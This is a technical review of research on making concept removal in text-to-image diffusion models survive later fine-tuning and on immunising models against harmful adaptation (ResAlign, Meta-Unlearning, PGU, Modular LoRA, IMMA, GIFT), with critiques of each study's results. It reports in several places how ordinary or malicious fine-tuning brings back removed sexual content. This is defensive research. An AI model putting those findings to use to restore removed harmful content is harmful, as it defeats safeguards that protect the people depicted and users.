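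An experiment that needs fairly little compute could help show whether fine-tuning reopens a suppressed route to the removed category or rebuilds the category from scratch. A researcher would give the original and restored models the same prompts and starting noise, then use LPIPS to measure how much their pictures differ. If fine-tuning had reopened a suppressed route, the two models should produce much the same pictures. If it had rebuilt the category, the restored model's pictures should match the prompts but show different people, poses and details. Because fine-tuning itself changes pictures, the experiment would also need a copy of the original model given the same fine-tuning without any removal.

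## Can a removal be trained to survive later fine-tuning?

Developers can train a removal to survive limited later fine-tuning, mostly on harmless images. *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-documented attempt, ResAlign. After 200 steps of training on harmless pictures, 1.9% of the ResAlign model's test images contained nudity, compared with 16.6% for ESD. Training on explicit pictures raised ResAlign's figure to about 24%, two-thirds of the unmodified model's 36%.

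### Simulating the later fine-tuning

An ordinary removal lowers the harm a model does as released. ResAlign adds a penalty on the harm that returns when the developer simulates somebody else's fine-tuning. If $\theta$ is the model to be released and $\theta_{FT}$ the same model after simulated fine-tuning, training minimises

$$L_{\text{harm}}(\theta) + \alpha R(\theta) + \beta\,\big[L_{\text{harm}}(\theta_{FT}) - L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)\big]$$

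In the main version, $L_{\text{harm}}$ is the negative of the denoising error on unsafe images, so lowering $L_{\text{harm}}$ makes the model worse at drawing them. $R$ measures how far the noise predictions on harmless prompts have moved from the original model's. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the last two terms.

The difficulty is in the gradient. To lower $L_{\text{harm}}(\theta_{FT})$, the training program has to know how a small change in the released weights would alter the weights after fine-tuning. Tracing that effect back through every fine-tuning step takes so much memory that a single A100, a large data-centre GPU, could handle only three steps. Li and colleagues therefore treat the fine-tuned model as the solution of a simpler problem:

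$$\theta_{FT} = \arg\min_{\theta'}\; L_{FT}(\theta') + \frac{1}{2\gamma}\lVert\theta'-\theta\rVert_2^2$$

Whoever fine-tunes the model later wants a low tuning loss $L_{FT}$ but, with only a few steps, doesn't move the weights far from their released values. The second term represents this limit, and a larger $\gamma$ lets the weights move further. The minimum value of such an expression, as a function of $\theta$, is called a Moreau envelope.

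At the minimum, the gradient of the whole expression is zero:

$$\nabla L_{FT}(\theta_{FT}) + \frac{1}{\gamma}(\theta_{FT}-\theta) = 0$$

Differentiating this with respect to $\theta$ shows how the solution moves when the starting point does. If $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the tuning loss at $\theta_{FT}$, the gradient that ResAlign needs is

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{harm}}(\theta_{FT}) = (I + \gamma H)^{-1}\,h$$

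where $h$ is the ordinary gradient of the harm loss, taken at the fine-tuned weights. In directions where the tuning loss curves sharply, fine-tuning ends up in much the same place wherever it began, so the formula gives the starting weights little influence. In flat directions the starting weights largely persist.

This needs only the final fine-tuned model, not the training steps that led to it. The inverse is still far too large to compute, so the program approximates it by starting from $x = 0$ and replacing $x$ with $h - \gamma Hx$ five times. With a single weight, $\gamma = 1$, $H = 0.5$ and $h = 1$, the values are 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.6875, and the exact answer is 0.667. The procedure converges only if every eigenvalue of $\gamma H$ lies between $-1$ and 1. With $H = 2$ instead, the values would be 1, $-1$, 3, $-5$ and 11. Li and colleagues found training less stable with a larger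 $\gamma$, which they attributed to noisier gradient estimates. Failure to converge may be another reason.

Nobody knows in advance how others will fine-tune a model, so ResAlign uses meta-learning to train against many possibilities. For each update, it samples several fine-tuning setups that vary in training images, learning rate, optimiser, loss, number of steps (from 5 to 30) and method (full fine-tuning or LoRA). It runs each setup from the current weights, computes the gradient described above and averages the gradients across setups.

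Varying the simulated fine-tuning during training makes the removal much more resilient. Without the resilience term, the model produced nudity in 22.7% of images after fine-tuning on one of the harmless sets. Adding the term with a fixed simulation reduced this only to 18.3%. Varying the images in the simulation reduced it to 3.2%, and varying the other settings as well reduced it to 1.9%. A model trained only against simulated full fine-tuning produced nudity in 2.8% of images after full fine-tuning but in 8.4% after LoRA.

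The more elaborate gradient also seems worth the extra training time. Many earlier methods leave out the factor $(I+\gamma H)^{-1}$. When Li and colleagues did the same, nudity on the harder of their two harmless sets was 16% instead of 7%, and training took 50 minutes instead of 58.

### A model with a single weight

A model with one weight, $w$, shows what this kind of protection costs. Suppose that later fine-tuning pulls the weight towards 1, with tuning loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(w'-1)^2$, and that the model produces harmful images whenever its weight is above 0.3. Writing $g$ for the tuning strength, which plays the part of $\gamma$, the later trainer minimises

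$$\tfrac{1}{2}(w'-1)^2 + \frac{1}{2g}(w'-w)^2$$

and ends up at

$$w' = \frac{w+g}{1+g}$$

An ordinary removal might release the model at $w = 0$, comfortably below the threshold. With $g = 1$ it lands at 0.5 and is harmful again. To finish no higher than 0.3, the model has to start at or below

$$w = 0.3 - 0.7g$$

| Tuning strength $g$ | Highest starting weight that stays safe | Where a model released at $-0.4$ ends up |
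|---|---|---|
| 1 | $-0.4$ | 0.30 |
| 3 | $-1.8$ | 0.65 |
| 9 | $-6$ | 0.86 |
| 99 | $-69$ | 0.99 |

A developer who prepares for $g = 1$ is protected only up to $g = 1$. The same release fails badly against $g = 9$, and the model would have to start at $-6$ to withstand it.

The margin needed below the threshold grows in proportion to the tuning strength, but the damage may grow faster. If the loss of quality is proportional to the square of the distance from 0.3, preparing for nine times as much tuning reduces quality by 81 times as much. Stronger tuning also reduces the developer's influence, since moving the starting weight by one unit moves the final weight by only $1/(1+g)$, which is a half at $g = 1$ and a tenth at $g = 9$. No finite starting weight keeps the final weight below the threshold for every $g$.

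A real network has many millions of weights, so it may have an alternative to starting further away, which is to settle where ordinary fine-tuning doesn't pull towards the harmful behaviour. Li and colleagues think ResAlign does something like this. They calculate that the expected rise in the harm loss after a small movement of the weights is about

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2d}\,\text{Tr}\big(\nabla^2 L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)\big)$$

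where $\sigma$ is the size of the movement, $d$ the number of weights and the trace the sum of the curvatures in all directions. On this account, ResAlign lasts because it finds a flat region of the harm loss.

The calculation assumes that fine-tuning moves the weights in random directions, but in the one-weight example the weight always moves towards 1. If harm rose in a straight line, its curvature would be zero, and the formula would predict no increase even though every step of tuning made the model worse. Li and colleagues point out that the sum of curvatures can also be small because large positive and negative values cancel. They offer the argument as a qualitative explanation, and it supports little more than that.

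### How well ResAlign held

In the main tests, Li and colleagues removed sexual content from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then fully fine-tuned each resulting model for 200 steps, one image at a time. They used two sets of harmless images, one from DreamBench++, a collection for teaching models new subjects and styles, and one from DiffusionDB, a collection of pictures people made with Stable Diffusion. The publisher of DreamBench++ certifies that it contains nothing harmful. Li and colleagues report no such assurance for DiffusionDB, so harmful images in it may partly explain why fine-tuning on it brought back more nudity than fine-tuning on DreamBench++ with every removal method.

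The table gives the percentage of images generated from 931 I2P prompts that contain nudity. Besides methods already discussed, it includes two variants of LCFDSD, which is designed to separate harmful from harmless images in the model's internal representation; RACE, which trains against adversarial prompts; and IMMA, which is designed to stop a model from learning a chosen concept.

| Method | Before fine-tuning | After DreamBench++ | After DiffusionDB |
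|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 6.8 | 16.6 | 22.1 |
| SafeGen | 12.0 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.8 | 10.4 | 29.8 |
| LCFDSD-NG | 7.9 | 22.4 | 24.7 |
| LCFDSD-LT | 18.3 | 24.7 | 28.3 |
| RACE | 3.1 | 12.7 | 21.7 |
| RECE | 4.3 | 7.4 | 11.6 |
| Receler | 6.3 | 14.2 | 18.3 |
| IMMA | not given | 7.5 | 13.2 |
| Meta-Unlearning | not given | 11.3 | 15.2 |
| ResAlign | 0.1 | 1.9 | 6.9 |

ResAlign has the lowest rate in every column, but partly because it started with a lower rate. On DiffusionDB its rate rose by 6.7 points, nearly the same as RECE's 7.3. On DreamBench++ the increases were 1.7 and 3.1 points. RECE was also the most durable method overall in the tests by Alam and colleagues, so its good result here is probably not due to chance. AdvUnlearn did badly in both studies, although Li and colleagues also fine-tuned its text encoder, which many users would not do.

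ResAlign's very low starting rate comes with damaged images. Its harm loss rewards bad denoising of unsafe images, so prompts for sexual content tend to produce mosaics, streaks or distorted bodies, which a nudity detector doesn't flag. Some innocent prompts that resemble these prompts have the same result. When Li and colleagues used ESD's removal loss instead, to get coherent pictures, the rate was 6.1% before fine-tuning and 8.2% and 11.8% after it. These increases are much smaller than plain ESD's, but the comparison isn't quite fair because this version was tested with LoRA training and plain ESD with full fine-tuning.

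On everyday captions, ResAlign's FID was 18.18, against 16.90 for the original model, and the CLIP score barely changed. *Erasure or Erosion?* (2026) tested for errors that FID would probably not detect, in how edited models combine objects, colours and positions. A version of ResAlign tuned to preserve quality had an average accuracy 2.8% below the original model's, and one tuned for safety was 5.7% below. Accuracy in placing objects in two dimensions fell more, by 11% to 13%.

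Li and colleagues also tried four techniques for teaching the model a new subject or style, two of which were not in the simulations. The nudity rate stayed at or below 0.5%, and the model learned the new material about as well as the original model did. On four other models, including SDXL, the rate was between 3% and 9% after LoRA training. Removal takes about an hour on one GPU and uses 25 GB of memory on average, with a peak of 56 GB. ESD takes 14 minutes, and AdvUnlearn takes three and a half hours.

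Removals are much harder to preserve when the fine-tuning images are explicit. Every method got worse as Li and colleagues mixed a larger share of explicit images into the harmless sets. At 20% or more, most of the other methods approached the unmodified model's rate, while ResAlign stayed well below it. The figure of about 24% comes from an experiment in which all the images were explicit and the training loss also pushed the weights away from their released values, which made little difference. Li and colleagues say that perfect resistance to harmful data may be impossible, because an attacker can teach the removed content as if it were new, and diffusion models learn from few examples.

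They also acknowledge that simulating fine-tuning requires more computation, that the Moreau envelope is only an approximation, that their detectors make mistakes, and that stronger attacks may appear.

The length of the tests is at least as much reason for caution. ResAlign was trained against runs of up to 30 steps and still held after 500, which is encouraging. But at one image per step, the model processes an image only 500 times. In the heaviest fine-tuning by Alam and colleagues, ten to twenty passes over about 5,000 photographs, the count is 50,000 to 100,000. Li and colleagues have published no results for ResAlign at that scale, and the one-weight example suggests that we shouldn't expect protection trained for a small $g$ to hold for a large one.

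In principle, a developer could put the loss from direct preference optimisation into ResAlign's objective. Li and colleagues say their framework accepts other removal losses, though the alternatives they tested came from ESD and Concept Ablation. The gradient weight $\sigma(-u)$ would suit this well, because it would concentrate training on the pairs that the simulated fine-tuning had undone. Combining the two methods would be a natural next experiment for DUO or AlignGuard. *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (2025) instead proposes replacing the usual removal with a form of memorisation.

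### Tying the removed content to what the model keeps

An image model from which nudity has been removed still retains related concepts such as skin, which can help it relearn nudity. In *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024) try to make this connection hinder relearning instead, by training the model so that fine-tuning on the removed content damages the related concepts it kept.

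Let $F$ be images of the removed content, $K$ images to keep, and $L$ the usual denoising error. After one or more simulated fine-tuning steps on $F$, Meta-Unlearning minimises

$$L_{\text{meta}} = -L(\theta_{FT}; F) - \zeta\,\big[L(\theta_{FT}; K) - L(\theta; K)\big]$$

The first part keeps the error on the removed content high even after fine-tuning. The second rewards any increase that fine-tuning causes in the error on the kept images, and $\zeta$ sets its weight. A developer adds both parts to an ordinary removal objective or applies them after a closed-form edit such as UCE.

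For one small step of size $\tau$, the formula reduces to

$$L_{\text{meta}} \approx -L(\theta; F) + \tau\lVert g_F\rVert_2^2 + \tau\zeta\, g_F^{\top}g_K$$

where $g_F$ and $g_K$ are the gradients of the error on the two sets. Shrinking $g_F$ slows relearning. Making $g_F^{\top}g_K$ negative sets the gradients against each other, so a step that lowers one error raises the other. Take $g_F = (1, 0)$, $g_K = (-0.5, 0.8)$ and $\tau = 0.1$. The step moves the weights by $(-0.1, 0)$, which lowers the error on the removed content by 0.1 and raises the error on the kept images by 0.05.

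The two aims partly conflict. If $g_F$ were zero, relearning would stall, but so would the damage. Suppose the gradients point in opposite directions and have lengths $f$ and $k$. The last two terms then sum to $\tau(f^2 - \zeta fk)$, which is smallest at $f = \zeta k/2$. Minimizing the objective therefore tends to leave some of the relearning gradient in place, because the damage depends on that gradient. A model that already fits the kept images well has a small average $k$, so the early damage may be slight.

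Gao and colleagues added the method to six removals from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then fine-tuned the models on explicit or harmless images. The table gives the percentage of images with nudity after 300 steps, on prompts for which the unmodified model produced nudity 97% of the time. ESD-f is a version of ESD that trains the whole U-Net.

| Removal | Explicit images, plain removal | Explicit images, with Meta-Unlearning | Harmless images, plain removal | Harmless images, with Meta-Unlearning |
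|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u, $\eta = 1$ | 34.5 | 26.1 | 14.8 | 4.2 |
| ESD-u, $\eta = 3$ | 33.8 | 26.8 | 6.3 | 2.8 |
| ESD-f, $\eta = 3$ | 55.6 | 33.1 | 14.8 | 5.6 |
| SDD | 54.2 | 48.6 | 18.3 | 7.7 |
| UCE | 36.6 | 25.4 | 26.8 | 4.2 |
| RECE | 22.5 | 13.4 | 7.7 | 5.6 |

Meta-Unlearning helped in every row. With every removal method except RECE, it cut nudity by a larger proportion after harmless fine-tuning than after malicious fine-tuning, which it was designed to resist. The published percentages are all multiples of 1/142, which suggests that each test used 142 images, so a gap of two or three percentage points would be only about three or four images.

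One can also read the results as a delay in the return of nudity. After 50 steps of fine-tuning on the explicit images in the table, plain SDD produced nudity in 33% of images, and the Meta-Unlearning version passed that level before step 100. With the three ESD variants, Meta-Unlearning reached the plain version's 50-step level by step 200. With UCE and RECE, it stayed below that level for all 300 steps. For most of these removals, an attacker therefore needed about one and a half to four times as many steps, though the runs were still short.

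There is less evidence that kept concepts destroy themselves. Gao and colleagues show pictures for the word "woman" over the first 12 steps of malicious fine-tuning of a UCE model. After one step the picture has no human features. Later pictures improve, though their quality remains fairly low. This looks like damage that further training gradually repairs. In the sample pictures, harmless fine-tuning didn't trigger it, which matters for ordinary users.

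Before fine-tuning, image quality was close to that of the plain removals. UCE's FID worsened from 17.59 to 19.20, while ESD-f's improved from 21.38 to 18.54.

Meta-Unlearning did noticeably worse in tests by Li and colleagues than in tests by Gao and colleagues. Harmless fine-tuning brought nudity back to between 31% and 42% of the unmodified model's rate in Li's tests, compared with 3% to 8% in Gao's. The gap is hard to interpret because the teams used different fine-tuning images, prompts and detectors, and each was testing its own method against rivals or baselines. The reported training times also differ, at 12 hours according to Li and colleagues and about two hours according to *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*.

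### Projected gradient unlearning

That last paper proposes a much cheaper step, which a developer adds after a removal. Projected gradient unlearning, or PGU, takes about six minutes and 12 GB of memory. The developer first chooses harmless concepts that look like the removed one, runs prompts for them through the model and records the inputs that reach each layer. The main directions among those inputs become the columns of a matrix $M$, and $P = MM^{\top}$ is the projection onto them. The developer then trains for another 100 steps, but subtracts part of each layer's gradient $G$ before applying it:

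$$G_{\perp} = G - GP$$

If a harmless input $r$ lies entirely within the recorded directions, then $Pr = r$ and $G_{\perp}r = 0$, so the extra training can't change how the layer responds to it.

This is a sound guarantee that the extra steps leave those responses alone. The paper goes further and claims that later fine-tuning "cannot undo the achieved erasure". That doesn't follow, because the projection applies to the developer's 100 updates. Someone who downloads the model uses an ordinary optimiser, which subtracts nothing. Any added durability has to come from where the 100 steps leave the weights. (The paper's geometric argument also has a sign the wrong way round. It says that fine-tuning undoes a removal when the gradients of the tuning loss and the removal loss have a positive product. A gradient step would then lower both losses, which strengthens the removal.)

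The tests covered Van Gogh's style and golf balls on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which was fine-tuned in ten stages on increasingly distant subjects. With ESD-u, PGU lowered the peak rate for Van Gogh's style from 71.4% to 28.6%. The paper counts this as complete protection because it treats content as revived only at 30% or above. PGU also delayed the return of golf balls from the first checkpoint to the fourth and lowered their peak rate from 75% to 40%. It made no difference to golf balls removed with ESD-x, which returned at the fourth checkpoint under every setting.

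Meta-Unlearning did better on golf balls, where its peak was 22.5%, and worse on Van Gogh, where its peak was 35.2%. The paper concludes that PGU suits styles, which are spread across many layers, and Meta-Unlearning suits compact objects. This is still a hypothesis, because the paper tested only one style and one object.

Choosing harmless concepts by appearance worked better than choosing them by meaning. Golf balls returned at the fourth checkpoint when the harmless concepts were pearls, eggs and marbles, but at the second when they were other sports balls. For nudity, the most similar-looking concepts would presumably be swimwear and bare skin, but PGU hasn't been tested on that case.

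For ESD models, the 100 extra steps continue training on ESD's loss. The published runs vary how much of the gradient the projection removes, but none omits the projection, so part of the benefit could come from the additional ESD training. The amount removed did matter, since Van Gogh's style returned late in the test when the projection removed very little or a great deal. A run without projection would take the developers six minutes and mostly settle how much of the benefit comes from the additional training.

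### Detaching the removal during fine-tuning

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Backfires*, propose keeping the removal separate from later fine-tuning. They start with further evidence that harmless training revives removed content. They fine-tuned models on sets of 5 to 848 Pokémon images. With SDD, some of the larger sets raised the share of unsafe images to as high as 70%. Small sets caused a quick early rise that then levelled off.

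With ESD, nudity came back before the pictures took on the cartoon style, so the model seemed to move back towards its original weights first and learn the new material afterwards. FLUX.1, whose developer hasn't said how it was made safe, changed in a similar way. When prompts asked for artists' signatures, they appeared in 3% of its images before fine-tuning and 25% after 2,000 steps on the Pokémon pictures, none of which had signatures.

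Removal held up worst when it was trained as a LoRA. When Kim and colleagues applied ESD as a LoRA and then trained a second LoRA on the Pokémon pictures, the share of unsafe images rose from 3.9% to 20.0%. When both ESD and the later fine-tuning updated the full weights, the share rose from 9.2% to 13.6%. DUO and AlignGuard also train their removals as LoRAs, so they may have the same weakness, although their losses differ from ESD's.

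To see what the second LoRA had learned, Kim and colleagues subtracted it from the original model. The modified model produced less nudity, even when prompted for it, so the user's add-on had evidently learned in part to reverse the removal. Loading such an add-on into the original model can also increase harmful content. One trained on five pictures of sneakers with the removal in place led to harmful content in 62% of images, compared with 32% for an add-on trained without the removal.

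Their remedy, Modular LoRA, follows from this. If $W_0$ is an original weight matrix and $\Delta W_{\text{safe}}$ the removal, the user detaches the removal, trains an add-on $\Delta W_{\text{ft}}^{*}$ on $W_0$ alone and then puts everything together:

$$W = W_0 + \Delta W_{\text{safe}} + \Delta W_{\text{ft}}^{*}$$

The add-on never trains with the removal present, so it can't learn to cancel the removal. The table shows the percentage of images with exposed body parts, averaged over three sets of anime-style training pictures that Kim and colleagues had checked by hand.

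| Removal and later training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ESD, both full | 11.5 | 27.4 |
| ESD, both LoRA | 4.5 | 17.1 |
| ESD, Modular LoRA | 4.5 | 6.1 |
| SDD, both full | 4.3 | 24.8 |
| SDD, both LoRA | 3.7 | 29.1 |
| SDD, Modular LoRA | 3.7 | 1.8 |

For nudity, this works about as well as ResAlign and takes almost no extra computation. It worked less well for a broader set of harmful content, where the share of inappropriate images rose from 41.4% to 48.7%, compared with 66.6% after ordinary LoRA training. In a test with DreamBooth, the modular version learned new subjects as well as full fine-tuning did.

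But Modular LoRA works only if the user cooperates. The user needs the original weights to detach the removal, so a developer who published a model in this form would also be releasing the unmodified version. The method does not stop an attacker, and Kim and colleagues call it an intermediate solution.

It is much better suited to a company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers. The company keeps both parts, trains the add-on without the removal, and returns only images from the combined model. It could also apply PGU's projection to the customer's own updates, so that the guarantee would hold to some extent during the later training. A developer who has published the weights can do neither, because whoever fine-tunes the model chooses the procedure.

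## Can a model be made to resist learning harmful content?

Developers can make an image model worse at learning specific content, at least when whoever fine-tunes it later uses methods close to those the developers expected. This often makes the model worse at harmless content too, and nearly all the published tests use old versions of Stable Diffusion.

Immunisation prepares a model before release so that fine-tuning it towards harmful content produces poor images. It assumes that the trainer has harmful pictures, whereas Li and colleagues designed ResAlign, a durable removal method, mainly to keep a removal in place during ordinary fine-tuning. Immunisation is also meant to work whether or not the model could already draw the content, so it could in principle make harmful content harder to learn than it is for an untreated model that never learned it.

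*Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets out three requirements for model immunization. The released model should still do its ordinary work well. No feasible fine-tuning should turn it into a useful harmful model. People with harmless purposes should be able to adapt it about as well as the original. The third is the hardest to combine with the second, because people with harmful and harmless purposes fine-tune in the same way.

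### IMMA: training against an imitated attacker

Earlier tools such as Glaze protect artists by making tiny changes to their pictures, so that a model trained on those pictures fails to learn their style. Artists have to apply these tools themselves. *IMMA* (Zheng and Yeh, 2023) proposes that the model's publisher provide the protection instead, by changing the model.

Let $\theta$ be the weights to be released, $\phi$ whatever the later trainer changes, and $L_A$ that trainer's loss. With two separate batches of the unwanted pictures, $x_1$ and $x_2$, IMMA tries to solve

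$$\max_{\theta}\; L_A(x_2;\theta,\phi^*) \quad \text{where} \quad \phi^* = \arg\min_{\phi}\; L_A(x_1;\theta,\phi)$$

The inner problem, on the right, simulates the trainer's search for the $\phi$ that best fits the pictures. The outer problem is to find released weights from which even the best $\phi$ fits badly.

Solving the inner problem completely in every round would take too long. IMMA therefore runs one step of the imitated training and copies the result into the model wherever $\phi$ and $\theta$ overlap. It then changes the cross-attention layers to raise the loss on the second batch. The next round continues the imitated training instead of restarting it. When Zheng and Yeh skipped the copying or restarted the imitated training each round, the model could still learn the concept.

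They also tried raising the loss without imitating a trainer. This damaged the model more generally. After they protected it against learning a particular wooden pot, it produced poor images when they tried to teach it a purse.

In the main tests, Zheng and Yeh started with versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from which ESD had removed one of ten objects or one of eight artists' styles. They applied IMMA and then used a LoRA to teach the model the removed concept again. The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the removed object after this retraining, with and without IMMA. The last two columns give the classifier's accuracy on the other nine objects, before and after IMMA.

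| Removed object | Relearned without IMMA | Relearned with IMMA | Other objects before IMMA | Other objects after IMMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garbage truck | 40.8 | 7.6 | 63.8 | 25.5 |
| Church | 73.4 | 11.8 | 82.3 | 70.0 |
| French horn | 80.2 | 0.4 | 64.9 | 57.6 |
| Parachute | 91.0 | 0.0 | 78.8 | 58.9 |
| Average of all ten | 45.5 | 2.2 | 70.6 | 49.3 |

Relearning almost stopped, but the model also lost about 21 points of accuracy on objects that were not meant to be blocked. Zheng and Yeh acknowledge this limitation. The loss ranged from 7 points for the French horn to 38 for the garbage truck.

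The protection was weaker for nudity. After fine-tuning on explicit images, the model without IMMA produced 40% as much nudity as the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the model with IMMA produced 20% as much. The main paper gives no figure for the protection's effect on harmless images.

### What IMMA did with subjects the model had never seen

Zheng and Yeh also tried to stop the model from learning ten new subjects, such as a particular car or chair, from four to six photographs each. This is a purer test of immunisation than restoring removed objects, because the model had not learned these particular subjects before.

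They measured protection by comparing the generated images with reference images of the subject. If $M$ is the similarity after fine-tuning, the similarity gap ratio is

$$\text{SGR} = \frac{M_{\text{without}} - M_{\text{with}}}{M_{\text{without}}}$$

where the subscripts refer to IMMA. A higher figure means better protection.

The result depends heavily on how one measures similarity. With DINO, an image-recognition network whose features capture fine visual detail, IMMA lowered similarity by 37% for textual inversion, 28% for DreamBooth with a LoRA and 12% for ordinary DreamBooth. With CLIP, the reductions were only 9%, 7% and 2%. Under ordinary DreamBooth, the generated images of a chair and a lighthouse were closer to the photographs with IMMA than without it.

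In the earlier tests with removed objects, the average reductions were 42% on DINO and 11% on CLIP. The images and training differed, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't suggest that IMMA blocks new content better than it blocks the return of removed content.

To check that users could still teach the model other subjects, Zheng and Yeh used a second ratio:

$$\text{RSGR} = \frac{M_{\text{other}} - M_{\text{target}}}{M_{\text{other}}}$$

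Here $M$ is the similarity between the images that the fine-tuned models produce with and without IMMA. The ratio was positive for every subject, with DINO averages between 28% and 47%. Zheng and Yeh conclude that IMMA doesn't hurt the learning of other concepts.

That conclusion is too strong, because a positive ratio means only that the blocked subject changed more than the others did. If the similarity is 0.9 for a harmless subject and 0.6 for the blocked one, the ratio is 33%. If IMMA lowered those similarities to 0.6 and 0.4, the ratio would still be 33%, even though the harmless subject had changed far more.

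### Using catastrophic forgetting as a defence

A neural network often loses an old skill when it trains on a new task. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and usually try to prevent it. *Leveraging Catastrophic Forgetting to Develop Safe Diffusion Models against Malicious Finetuning* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) proposes using it to protect a model.

In this approach, the developer trains the model before release on clean images while pushing its representation of harmful images away from them, so that it forgets how to make real harmful images. Anyone who later fine-tunes it on harmful images has to teach it what is effectively a new task. Pan and colleagues expect the model to learn that task badly and its other abilities to get worse in the process.

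The pushing comes from contrastive learning, which trains a model to place different classes of data far apart. Let $f$ be the latent that the model predicts for a harmful prompt, and let $m_h$ and $m_c$ be the centres of the harmful and clean latents. For each harmful prompt the loss adds

$$\lVert f-m_h\rVert_2^2 - \lambda_c\max\!\big(0,\;\lVert f-m_c\rVert_2^2 - l\big)$$

The first part should hold the harmful predictions together, and the second rewards distance from the clean ones. But in the experiments, Pan and colleagues set $\lambda_c = 1$ and $l = 0$. The squared terms in $f$ then cancel, and what remains is

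$$2f^{\top}(m_c - m_h) + \text{constant}$$

If the centres stay fixed, this loss term pushes every harmful prediction in the same direction, away from the clean centre, and with the same force however far the prediction has already moved. It no longer gathers the harmful predictions around a centre of their own. The term has no built-in limit, so the limits have to come from its tiny weight in the total loss, the short training run of 200 steps and the clean images mixed into that run.

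The method also changes what the model learns to predict for harmful prompts, in one of two ways. Latent transformation applies a rotation-like matrix and a shift to the harmful latents. Noise guidance trains on harmful images with noise whose average is, for example, $-1$ instead of the usual 0. Image generation still starts from ordinary noise, so a model trained this way should remove the wrong amount when someone asks for harmful content.

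Pan and colleagues tested sexual and violent content on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1. The table gives the results for sexual content, with percentages before and after harmful fine-tuning. The automated check flagged an image if either NudeNet or Q16 did, and three people also judged the images. The last column gives a predicted rating of how attractive the clean images look.

| Model | Flagged by software | Judged harmful by people | Rating of clean images |
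|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 44 → 46 | 2.3 → 4.7 | 6.73 |
| with latent transformation | 25 → 20 | 1.0 → 1.3 | 6.27 |
| with noise guidance | 27 → 26 | 1.3 → 1.3 | 6.32 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 36 → 42 | 9.7 → 10.0 | 6.70 |
| with latent transformation | 24 → 25 | 1.0 → 0.3 | 6.74 |
| with noise guidance | 23 → 24 | 4.0 → 0.0 | 6.69 |

Harmful fine-tuning hardly changed the protected models, as Pan and colleagues intended. But the fine-tuning lasted only 20 steps, compared with 300 in the tests of Meta-Unlearning. Twenty steps did bring back some of the celebrities that MACE had removed, so the result is some evidence of protection, but 20 steps is very little training on which to base a claim about malicious trainers.

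The rates of inappropriate images are also hard to interpret, because the software flagged around ten to twenty times as many Stable Diffusion 1.4 images as people did, even before the model was protected. By the software's count, a fifth or more of the protected model's images were still inappropriate. But people flagged so few of the unprotected model's images that 100 prompts can't show much improvement in their ratings. The improvement is clearer for Stable Diffusion 2.1, where protection reduced the share of images that people flagged after fine-tuning from 10% to nearly zero.

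Clean images seem only slightly worse. The rating fell by about 0.4 on version 1.4 and barely changed on version 2.1, and the CLIP scores changed by at most about 0.02. However, these measurements are of the model as released, so they don't show whether a user can still teach it a harmless subject.

### GIFT: damaging harmful representations and repairing the rest

Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025) argue in *GIFT* that IMMA does too much damage. Their method also has two levels, but neither imitates an attacker. The lower level trains the whole U-Net on safe images with the usual denoising loss. The upper level changes only the cross-attention layers, to make the model worse at the harmful concept. Training alternates between the two.

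For harmful images $x_h$, the upper level minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\epsilon_\theta(x_h)-\epsilon\rVert_2^2\big] + \beta\sum_j \text{MSE}(z_j, n_j)$$

The first term raises the denoising error on harmful images. Abdalla and colleagues argue that this isn't enough, because the inner layers may still carry the information needed to recover the content through later training. The second term therefore acts on the activations $z_j$, the numbers that layer $j$ passes on. It pulls them towards $n_j$, random noise with the same mean and variance. The technique, called representation noising, comes from work on language models.

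The term may not do quite what its name suggests. For a single activation $z$ and a noise target with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the average squared distance is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(z-n)^2\big] = (z-\mu)^2 + \sigma^2$$

which is lowest at $z=\mu$. Because training draws new noise each time, the pull on an activation is on average towards the layer's mean, and not towards any particular noise pattern. In a layer with a mean of 1, an activation of 3 gets pulled down and one of $-1$ gets pulled up. That would flatten the differences between activations, which also destroys information about the harmful concept, so the term can still serve its purpose.

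Abdalla and colleagues offer an explanation for why alternating the steps should protect safe content. If $g_s$ and $g_h$ are the gradients of the safe loss and the immunisation loss, $H_h$ holds the second derivatives of the latter, and $a$ and $b$ are the step sizes, then one safe step followed by one immunising step changes the cross-attention weights $\psi$ to about

$$\psi - a\,g_s - b\,g_h + ab\,H_h g_s$$

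The last term moves the weights towards places where the two gradients agree more, so that immunising the model interferes less with preserving it. This effect is real, but its factor is the product of two step sizes. If both were 0.001, the factor would be a millionth, compared with a thousandth for each of the ordinary terms. A simpler explanation for the better preservation is that each object model was trained repeatedly on 500 safe images. A run in which the losses were simply added together would help to tell the two explanations apart, but the main text doesn't report one.

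Abdalla and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 26 objects, ten artists' styles and pornographic images. They immunised each model on one set of pictures and attacked it with another, mostly using DreamBooth. The protection also held in the sample images they show from a LoRA attack, although they had not immunised the models against LoRA.

GIFT blocked the learning of objects somewhat less thoroughly than IMMA but kept quality on harmless subjects much closer to that of an undefended model. A model with only an ESD removal relearned Van Gogh's style by step 100, while GIFT prevented this until about step 600. After that, the GIFT-protected model produced near-copies of its training pictures but couldn't apply the style to a new subject such as a cat.

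Abdalla and colleagues consider this limited memorisation acceptable, even useful, because it leaves room for harmless learning. That view is reasonable for an artist's style, where the harm lies in making new works. It is less convincing for explicit content. An attacker gains little from a copy of a picture they already have, but a slightly altered version can still be harmful.

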